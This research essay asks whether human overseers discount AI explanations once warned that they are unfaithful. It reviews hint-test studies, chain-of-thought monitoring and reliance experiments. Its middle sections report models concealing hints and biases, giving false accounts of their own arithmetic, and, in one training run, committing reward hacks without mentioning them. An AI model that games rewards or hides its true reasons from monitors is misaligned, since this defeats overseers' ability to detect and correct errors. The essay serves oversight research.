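# Do human overseers keep relying on AI explanations after being warned that they are unfaithful?

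## What is an unfaithful explanation, and what would it mean to keep relying on one?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give an answer and explain how they reached it. Where mistakes would be serious, organisations often have a human overseer decide whether to accept the answer, and the overseer usually reads the explanation too. The explanation can be unfaithful, meaning that it leaves out or misstates what produced the answer. Developers and regulators could warn overseers about this, but it is unclear whether a warning would change what overseers accept, reject or check, because no known experiment has randomly given some overseers a warning specifically about unfaithful reasoning and withheld it from others. Most of the evidence comes from related research on AI explanations in general, disclaimers, retracted information and how an initial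 number influences later estimates. Interpreting that evidence requires being clear about what counts as an unfaithful explanation and what counts as relying on one.

### The overseer's task

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft reports on head CT scans. One draft reads "no acute haemorrhage", followed by six lines of reasoning that go through the brain region by region. The radiologist on duty can sign the draft, overrule it, or examine the scan more closely. Suppose also that the model wrote a clean report partly because the referral note said "routine follow-up", and that the reasoning never mentions the note.

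*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when its operation or output creates a risk. One form is error detection, which means spotting inadequate behaviour and deciding whether to override the system. The radiologist is doing error detection, with the six lines as part of the evidence.

Text of this sort takes several forms. A chain-of-thought, or reasoning trace, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Because the model generates each word based on the earlier ones, the trace can affect the answer. A summary of reasoning is a shorter text made from the trace. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what looks like a summary instead of the raw trace. An after-the-fact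 explanation is written after the answer to justify it, and a different model can write it. In the paper's experiment, DeepSeek V3 wrote justifications for answers that DeepSeek R1 had given. A self-report is any statement a model makes about itself, such as its reply to "how did you get that?"

### Faithful, plausible and correct

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation faithful if it identifies the causally important factors behind an output and correctly describes how they worked together. It need not list every internal computation. They break the idea into four criteria:

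- Causal relevance: each step has to matter. If a reader could replace a step with its negation and the model would still give the same answer, the step was decoration.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion has to depend on the stated reasoning, which rules out a sound argument written to dress up a choice already made.
- Completeness: nothing critical may be missing.
- Soundness: the steps should follow proper standards of reasoning.

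The last criterion, soundness, fits poorly with the other three. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a model can reason badly and that soundness is then not strictly required, yet they also call all four criteria jointly necessary. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a test set for judging individual traces, states more clearly that a trace can contain a wrong calculation and still be faithful if the model actually reasoned that way.

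Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still fail to capture the computations that shaped the output. In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the after-the-fact justifications, which a different model had written, but for only 56.5% of the raw traces from the model that had produced the answers.

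The answer can also be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. All eight can be illustrated with one problem, finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The third side is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. The triangle, the false hint and the unexplained switch from 16 to 13 come from Barez and colleagues; the remaining cases are made up.

| Faithful? | Plausible? | Answer | What happened |
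|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Right (30) | The model works out the third side, adds the three sides and writes down those steps. |
| Yes | Yes | Wrong (31) | The model takes the same route but slips in the final addition, and the slip stands there among tidy steps. |
| Yes | No | Right (30) | The model retrieves the total from memory and writes only that it remembered it. |
| Yes | No | Wrong (35) | The model guesses and writes that it guessed. |
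| No | Yes | Right (30) | The model copies 30 from an answer key in the prompt and writes a derivation from Pythagoras. |
| No | Yes | Wrong (32) | The prompt contains the false hint "5 + 12 + 13 = 32". The model copies 32 and writes a derivation that leaves the hint out. |
| No | No | Right (30) | The text puts the third side at 16, then uses 13 without comment and arrives at 30. |
| No | No | Wrong (32) | The model copies the false hint and surrounds it with steps that contradict one another. |

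A reader cannot tell from a neat derivation ending in 30 whether the model worked out the answer or copied it.

Even when a trace did steer the answer, readers can misunderstand how it did so. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, deleted single sentences from the traces of two reasoning models and recorded which deletions changed a later sentence. They then showed 80 people a target sentence with four earlier ones and asked which of the four it had depended on. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The problems were easy school arithmetic and the participants had degrees, so difficulty with the subject probably doesn't explain the errors.

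### The case of 36 + 59

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced how the model's internal features, which are patterns of activity that a person can interpret, affected one another and led to an output. They found two paths running in parallel. One estimated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other found the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the paths gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

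The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers had traced a different one. They also had evidence that the model used the table to produce its output. In another text that called for the same kind of sum, they swapped the "6 plus 9" feature for a "9 plus 9" one, and the last digit of the output changed from 5 to 8.

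Anthropic suggests that the mismatch may arise because the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but has to learn to do arithmetic directly, without such hints, and so develops its own methods. Anthropic also warns that the tracing captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. The trace is therefore better evidence that the two paths existed than that they were the only ones.

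Barez and colleagues treat the addition case as an omitted shortcut, a breach of completeness, and call such an account "lossy, not false", meaning that it is useful once somebody has validated it. They reserve "actively misleading" for cases where a model follows a hint and then describes a decision process other than the one it used. Calling the addition explanation lossy seems generous, because the model named a specific step, carrying the 1, that the tracing had not found. The model also wrote the explanation after giving the answer, so it cannot have helped to produce 95 and was strictly a self-report, not a chain-of-thought.

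Like Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B adds this way. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes its addition module, which works on circular representations of numbers. Self-reports are sometimes accurate, though. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) collects studies in which models could sometimes state a rule they had learned implicitly, and in which training improved this ability. But an accurate report may not come from introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because it learned the phrase in training. In the tests that *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examined, a simple statistical classifier that saw only the input did as well as the model reporting on itself.

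### Relying on the answer and relying on the account

Someone who only needs the sum of 36 and 59 isn't harmed by believing the model's explanation that it carried the one, because the answer is 95 either way. The explanation becomes harmful when someone uses it to predict how the model will do on other sums. Carrying works for numbers of any length, so a person who believed the explanation would expect the model to add ten-digit numbers equally well. The model actually combines a rough estimate with a memorised table, which may not work as well for longer numbers.

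The radiologist is in the same position. A warning that the model's explanations may be unfaithful directly affects only the belief that the six lines are why the draft reports no haemorrhage. It is not evidence about how often the drafts are right. After the warning, the radiologist still has reason to sign if the department has audited the drafts and found 97 in 100 correct, but not if the only reason was that the six lines read like a careful inspection. Some of the lines may also describe things the radiologist can see on the scan, and those lines are good evidence once someone has checked them, wherever they came from.

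So an overseer who keeps accepting answers after a warning has not necessarily ignored it. To show that people keep relying on a discredited explanation, an experimenter would need to show some overseers only the answer and others the answer with its explanation, and warn half of each group. Continued reliance would be the extra acceptance the explanation still produces among warned overseers, beyond what its checkable content justifies. A more direct way to test whether overseers believe the explanation would be to ask them to predict whether this draft would have come out differently if the referral note had said "sudden collapse".

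### How researchers measure reliance

Most studies measure reliance on the AI's answer. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the person's final decision matches the AI's. It overstates the AI's influence because people often reach the same answer before they see the AI's. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found that people initially disagreed with the AI in only about a third of cases across ten datasets on AI advice.

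In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 participants answer each question, read the AI's advice, and answer again. Their reliance analysis excluded cases where the first answer already matched the advice, because agreement in those cases doesn't show reliance. Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is right.

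For numerical judgments researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice is 0 if a person keeps their first estimate and 1 if they adopt the advice in full. In one task, Bo and colleagues asked participants to estimate the number of chickpeas in a jar that held 403. Suppose a participant first guesses 300, the AI suggests 500, and the participant settles on 450. The weight of advice is (450 − 300) / (500 − 300) = 0.75. Suppose a warning makes another participant with the same first guess and the same advice more cautious, and they settle on 350. The weight drops to 0.25, but this estimate is off by 53, while the first participant's was off by 47. The formula doesn't include the true number, so a lower weight shows that the advice had less influence but doesn't show whether the person's judgment improved.

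The measure can also take extreme values when the advice is close to the first guess. One participant in Bo and colleagues' study moved from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544, which gives a weight of −69.3. Bo and colleagues excluded such outliers. Measured reliance also depends heavily on the cut-off. Their participants relied on the advice in 79.7% of trials if any shift towards it counts as reliance, but in 32.7% if only near-total adoption counts.

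Stated trust is the weakest of the common measures, since people may say they distrust a system and follow it anyway. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish between scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). They observe that studies often infer the first two from the third. In one search experiment they review, participants reported a more satisfying experience with the AI tool even when their decisions were less accurate.

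### Accepting less without judging better

A warning can make an overseer more suspicious of everything, or it can help them tell good output from bad. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed describing this difference with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can detect something from how readily they report it.

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong. H is the share of right answers that the overseer accepts, and F is the share of wrong answers accepted. The overseer's discrimination between right and wrong answers is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. The overseer's general leaning is c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], which is negative if they tend to accept answers and positive if they tend to reject them. The numbers below are invented.

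| | Right answers accepted (of 50) | Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | Total accepted | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 40 | 30 | 70 | 60 | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Warning that only raises suspicion | 20 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 0.59 | +0.55 |
| Warning that helps tell right from wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80 | 1.68 | 0 |

The suspicious overseer accepts 20 fewer wrong answers than before but also rejects 20 more right ones. The overseer therefore makes as many mistakes as before, and is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a study that reported only over-reliance, this would look like a success, and an accuracy score alone would not show the change. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) raises this second problem for evaluations of AI-assisted decisions generally.

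Shifts of this kind do occur, at least in AI models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used models as the overseers and lengthened the trace beside each recommendation. The most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%, while detection of planted errors across all the models, already above 99%, hardly changed. People may well behave differently. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer in 34% of cases when it was right and about 20% when it was wrong, so they were only somewhat able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

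An even split of right and wrong answers is convenient for experiments, but it favors suspicious overseers. The AI in those pooled datasets was right 77% of the time. At that rate, the suspicious overseer in the table would make about 49 correct decisions in 100 instead of about 71, with no change in the ability to spot an error.

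## How often are AI explanations unfaithful, and how far should a warned overseer discount them?

Nobody can directly compare a model's explanation with its actual reasons, so researchers plant a reason themselves and check whether the explanation mentions it. Most published figures on unfaithfulness come from this method, called the hint test.

### The hint test

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. A trial went like this:

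1. Young asked the model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer, say B.
2. Young picked a wrong option at random, say D, and asked the question again with a hint pointing to D. One hint was a sentence stating that a Stanford professor with expertise in the subject believed the answer was D.
3. If the model switched to D, the hint had influenced it. If it stayed with B or moved to C, the trial dropped out of the score.
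4. An AI judge read the reasoning trace from the second run and decided whether it acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer.

The faithfulness rate is the number of trials in which the trace acknowledged the hint, divided by the number in which the hint changed the answer.

The method dates to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts and found that these changed models' answers but were not mentioned in their written reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic researchers applied it to reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints in 25% of the cases where they influenced its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

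Young's own rates were mostly higher, at 69.7% overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size did little to predict the rate, but the kind of hint mattered a lot. Models acknowledged a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor hint 53.9%, and a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5%. This is a problem for oversight because ordinary users often apply social pressure without meaning to. For example, the radiologist's referral note marked "routine follow-up" is more like the professor hint than the stolen answer key.

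These rates cover only trials in which the hint worked, about a third of those with text hints, so they are not the share of all explanations that are faithful. In roughly one in ten of all trials with text hints, therefore, the hint influenced the answer and the explanation did not acknowledge it. Every prompt had a hint planted in it.

How often an overseer sees the hint mentioned also depends on whether they read the reasoning trace or the final answer. A rougher keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of the final answers that a user would read. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers.

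### Why the rates disagree

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a judge with a broader definition of acknowledgment. The scoring method alone can change the figure by about 13 percentage points. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 traces in three ways. A keyword search gave 74.4%, adding a panel of three AI judges for the cases without a keyword match gave 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 judging alone gave 69.7%.

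The gap was widest for the professor hint, at 97.3% with the panel and 53.9% with Sonnet. The two disagreed on 885 of those traces, and Sonnet was stricter on 883 of them. Most of these traces mentioned the professor, but Sonnet didn't classify the answer as depending on the professor's view. A model can mention the professor's opinion and then argue for that answer as if it had reached it independently. The choice of judge also changed the model rankings, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the panel and seventh under Sonnet. A bare mention is still useful to an overseer because it shows where to look.

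Other researchers dispute the hint test itself. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) argues that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove a trace unfaithful. When models had more room to reason, they mentioned the hint far more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. The paper's 2025 version adds that a model computes many things in parallel, so a step-by-step account has to omit some of them. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that the hidden hint may nudge the reasoning as it unfolds. If so, the trace helped produce the answer and omits only the hint's influence.

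This is a fair objection to calling such traces fabrications, but it does less to reassure the overseer. Someone deciding whether to sign a report needs to know about the referral note, even if leaving it out counts as a gap rather than a falsehood.

The test may also miss unfaithful explanations in the trials it drops. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading hint in 67% to 76% of cases, and that many models often failed to mention the hint in those cases too. I would hesitate to count these omissions as unfaithful, because a hint that didn't change the answer may not belong in an explanation of it.

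### Ordinary prompts, with nothing planted

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithfulness without planting hints. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer has to be yes and the other no. They asked each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched its general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type.

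One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrote that places on different continents aren't south of one another in any meaningful sense, and again answered no. It gave that wrong answer in 126 of 200 runs. Each trace looks coherent by itself, and the change in reasoning is visible only when the two are compared, which an overseer with one output can't do.

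GPT-4o-mini was the worst model, with unfaithful answers on 13.5% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 was at 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking was at 0.04%, or two pairs. The same Claude model left out three-quarters of the hints that swayed it in Anthropic's test. These figures don't conflict, because the hint test starts from cases where a hidden influence is known to exist, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted how often one particular influence, a lean towards yes or no, appeared strongly across all their pairs. Neither figure measures the share of unfaithful explanations in a hospital's queue. Arcuschin and colleagues also acknowledge that rewording a question might change which facts a model recalls, though they found signs of the lean inside the models before the reasoning began.

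### Asking the model afterwards

Self-reports did worse in the clearest recent test. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which nearly always included Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning trace, as if the model had written it, giving a reason to leave Einstein out. Some reasons were plausible (pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name) and others were extreme (Einstein was human, and the model hated humans). The expected item appeared in over 99% of lists before the insertion and in 7% to 44% after it, depending on the model and the reason.

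When Hao and colleagues asked why the item was missing, the models disclosed the extreme reason in 1.0% to 17.9% of replies and the plausible one in 14.2% to 70.9%. In their other replies, they gave a respectable reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields. One reply that disclosed the reason described the contents of the model's private reasoning section, so the model could evidently still read the inserted text.

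These disclosure rates may be too low, because the paper is unclear about which runs included the follow-up question. Its method section describes asking the question only when the item had disappeared, but the paper counts 30,000 follow-ups, one for every run with an inserted reason. If the count is right, some models had to explain an omission they hadn't made. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 44% of lists after a plausible reason, so its 35.3% disclosure rate could be as high as 63% among the lists that left it out. The correction would barely change the lowest rate, 1.0% for Qwen3-8B, because that model dropped the item in 92% of lists.

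### A training run that hid the shortcuts

Training can change how much a model's written reasoning reveals. Google analysed a small existing run, which fed into no production model, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on that reasoning. The results appear in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). The analysis looked at reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well with the grader without doing the task properly. During the run, hacking-related terms fell by 61%, while features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

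If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, then for every 100 hacks at the start there would have been 126 by the end, and silent hacks would have risen from 11 to about 46. Mentions would have fallen from 89 to about 80, so anyone counting only mentions would have seen an improvement. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the fall.

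Grading a model's reasoning during training may not always make that reasoning less useful for monitoring. OpenAI once did this by accident, and presented evidence that its models' reasoning remained useful for monitoring. Redwood Research, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

### Unfaithful but still informative

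METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks the hint test sets the wrong standard. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR treats the trace as a scratchpad and considers whether a reader can detect what the model was doing, even if the trace misdescribes it. Suppose a hint reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then later adds 7. The dream is invented, but a reader can still see that the number didn't come from solving the problem.

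METR used maths questions that the models had failed ten times out of ten, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the hint. It also made many hints harder, so that a model would have to work through them in writing. In 21,272 runs with these harder hints, METR found only three in which the trace plausibly neither showed the working nor mentioned the hint. OpenAI's o3, given the trace but not the hint, detected 99.3% of hint use and correctly cleared 96.2% of the runs without a hint. It did almost as well on hints so easy that the models needed no written working. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, likewise argues that faithfulness is unnecessary for most practical purposes, as long as an observer can identify the behaviour that matters.

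METR's conditions favoured the detector. The models often ignored the hints, so METR wrote what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to make them comply, and it acknowledges that this may have led them to mention hints more than usual. The questions were also too hard for the models to solve without the hints, so a correct answer with no working to support it looks suspicious. A clean CT report is less likely to raise suspicion, because most scans of that kind may well be clean. A phrase in a referral note can also influence a report without any written working.

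### How far to discount

A warning about unfaithfulness doesn't weaken an argument that the overseer can check. Anyone with a map can confirm the hemisphere argument about the Ajay River, and a reader can see that the argument for the reverse answer is bad without knowing about the model's bias. Ignoring both would discard a sound argument for no gain. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a forum essay, criticises this kind of generalised scepticism but grants that traces don't always reflect how a model solved a problem.

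Checking the steps protects the overseer less when the explanation weighs evidence. A model biased towards reporting scans as normal can list six true observations that support a normal report and omit a seventh that points to a problem. The radiologist could confirm all six and still miss a bleed. The apparent agreement among the observations deserves very little weight, because the model might have presented the same agreement for an abnormal scan.

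A reasoning trace can also be evidence of how the model behaved, and it is much more informative when it reveals a problem than when it looks clean. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs are bad, and that the reasoning reveals a problem in 40% of the bad ones and wrongly suggests one in 2% of the good ones.

| | Trace reveals a problem | Trace looks clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
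| Bad outputs | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Good outputs | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| All outputs | 39 | 961 | 1,000 |
| Share that are bad | 51% | 3.1% | 5% |

A flag raises the risk tenfold, from 5% to 51%. A clean trace only lowers it to 3.1%, because most of the bad outputs have clean traces too. In general, if p is the share of outputs that are bad, d the share of bad outputs that the trace reveals, and f the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags:

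risk after a flag = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

risk after a clean trace = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Measured rates can replace the invented ones in the illustration. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) had AI raters read traces from a Gemma model, cut off before the decision, and predict whether the model would recommend honesty or deception. They were right on about 97% of the traces that ended in honesty and 53% of those that ended in deception. The raters detected deception better than chance, because they wrongly predicted it for only about 3% of the honest traces, although the paper describes the 53% figure as no better than chance. In the next table, the share of bad outputs is always 5%. For Google's run, a hack counts as revealed if the model mentioned it, and the false-alarm rate is the 2% from the illustration.

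| Rates taken from | Bad outputs revealed | Good outputs wrongly flagged | Risk after a flag | Risk after a clean trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 40% | 2% | 51% | 3.1% |
| *Think Before You Lie* | 53% | 3% | 48% | 2.5% |
| Google's run, at the end | 63.6% | 2% (assumed) | 63% | 1.9% |
| Google's run, at the start | 88.8% | 2% (assumed) | 70% | 0.6% |
| METR's detector | 99.3% | 3.8% | 58% | 0.04% |

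How much a clean trace should reassure an overseer depends almost entirely on the share of bad outputs that traces reveal. With METR's detector, a clean trace would nearly rule out a bad output. The value of a flag depends more on the false-alarm rate. If that rate rose from 2% to 10% in the illustration, only 17% of flagged outputs would be bad. Both also depend on how common bad outputs are. If 20% of outputs were bad, with the false-alarm rate still at 2% and the illustration's detection rate unchanged, 83% of flagged outputs and 13% of those with clean traces would be bad.

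All the measured rates come from AI systems reading traces or from counts of what the traces contained, and a person reading quickly may notice less. The calculation also assumes that the rates stay constant, but training changed them in Google's run, and new designs could change them too. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* carried a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequential text, where someone reading the trace could not follow it.

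Whether a warning should change what an overseer does depends on how bad a missed error is compared with the burden of a check. An overseer might believe that traces reveal 90% of problems, then learn from a warning that the figure is 40%. With the illustration's other numbers, the risk behind a clean trace rises from 0.5% to 3.1%. If a check always finds the error, checking is worthwhile when a missed error is more than about 32 times as bad as having to check, down from about 187 times before the warning. An overseer for whom a miss is 100 times as bad should start checking outputs with clean traces. If it is only 10 times as bad, the overseer should keep accepting them, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, the overseer should have been checking them all along. Researchers who find that a warning left acceptance unchanged therefore need to know how bad a missed error is for the overseers before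 concluding that they ignored the warning.

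## What do AI explanations do to people's judgments when nobody warns them?

A warning about explanations can only remove influence that the explanations had in the first place. Several experiments measured that influence without warning anyone.

### Adding reasons to an answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw an answer to each question from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose text the researchers had generated with ChatGPT. Answers came alone, with a paragraph of supporting reasons, with three links to sources, or with both. Each participant saw each of these four formats once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, but didn't know that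 half the answers were wrong.

| What people saw | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Answer and reasons | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Answer, reasons and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The last two columns are calculated from the percentages. d′ measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, and a more negative c means that they accepted answers more readily. When people saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, so d′ is below zero. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, and the wrong answers probably sounded more plausible. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to everyday questions, but the differences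 between the rows are still informative.

Adding reasons made people agree with Theta more often, by 11 points when it was right and by nearly 5 points when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between those two increases, so it is unclear whether the reasons helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The explanations also made people less curious. Participants could write a follow-up question for Theta. When Theta gave a wrong answer without reasons, 65.3% wrote one, compared with 27.6% when it gave reasons. For overseers, who are supposed to look into doubtful outputs, this drop may matter more than the 5-point rise in agreement.

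Sources worked better. On their own, they raised agreement with Theta's right answers and lowered agreement with its wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

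The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but overseers can't count on that. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which looks at how users scrutinise chatbot answers, cites earlier evidence that citations can raise trust even when they support the answer poorly. Kim and colleagues' data also contain a hint of this, since adding links to a wrong answer raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale.

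People also relied less on wrong answers whose explanations visibly contradicted themselves. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. The one about Brazil gave the answer as yes, then put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, and with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. However, the contradictions occurred on only three questions, which people may have been less likely to get wrong anyway. I find the 69.7% more striking than the gap, because people agreed that often even though the explanations contained the evidence against their own answers.

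### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Theta's reasons were short paragraphs written to support an answer. Palod and colleagues tested reasoning traces as well. They gave high-school graduates, who had studied the subjects but would struggle with the problems, eight questions each from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI answered four of them wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

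Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw either DeepSeek R1's raw trace, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was right, or a two-sided explanation giving reasons it might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
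| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read traces accepted more of the right answers than people who saw no explanation, but not more of the wrong ones (54.0% versus 54.2%). They also had the highest d′ of the five groups. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 41.9% with traces and 47.3% with the answer alone. These figures don't support the paper's conclusions that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right from wrong. The first conclusion fits the one-sided explanation better, since acceptance of both right and wrong answers rose in that group.

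None of these differences is well established. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a gap of up to 14 points between two groups. The two-sided explanation's advantage over the answer alone was only 7 points, and reliably detecting a gap that small would take about 800 judgments of wrong answers per group. The 14.6-point rise in right answers accepted with traces is barely larger than chance could easily produce, and only if each person's four judgments are independent, which they probably aren't.

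If the two-sided result holds up, much of it may come from people becoming more reluctant to accept any answer. Compared with the one-sided explanation, the two-sided explanation cut acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of right answers by 6, and most of the change is in c. This would be expected, because the model is prompted to argue against every answer, including the right ones. In the paper's worked example, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed mistakes that somebody could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half. A reader who can't do the integral can't tell whether the AI made that mistake.

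Participants in Palod and colleagues' study also rated whether a trace helped them understand the AI, and their ratings suggest that people rely heavily on the impression a trace makes. The published percentages imply that participants accepted about 84% of the wrong answers whose traces they called helpful, and about 22% of the wrong answers whose traces they didn't. The impression was a poor guide to accuracy, since about 55% of the answers with helpful traces were right, against 44% of the others. Some participants may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer, so the 62-point gap in acceptance probably overstates the trace's own influence.

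### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length of explanations. They asked 179 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right, for 40 answers each. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third kind only stated how sure the model was, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

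People thought answers were more likely to be right when they came with short explanations than with none, and more likely still when the explanations were long. But the explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the chance that a person would rate a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing gives 0.50. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. The probabilities that the models internally assigned to their answers scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations conveyed very little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful.

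The wording of an explanation could help people somewhat in judging whether the model's answer was right. Steyvers and colleagues varied how sure the explanations sounded, and people thought the model was considerably less likely to be right when the explanation included "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones better. But people's own answers to the questions became no more accurate, perhaps because they didn't know enough to find a better answer than the model's.

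These results are somewhat at odds with those for the traces, which were long and seemed to help. One possible reason is that Steyvers and colleagues had the models explain an answer that was already fixed, in a prescribed tone. A raw trace comes before the answer and may contain hesitations and corrections that a reader can use. Palod and colleagues' groups are too small to settle whether this explains the difference.

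### How much a warning could remove

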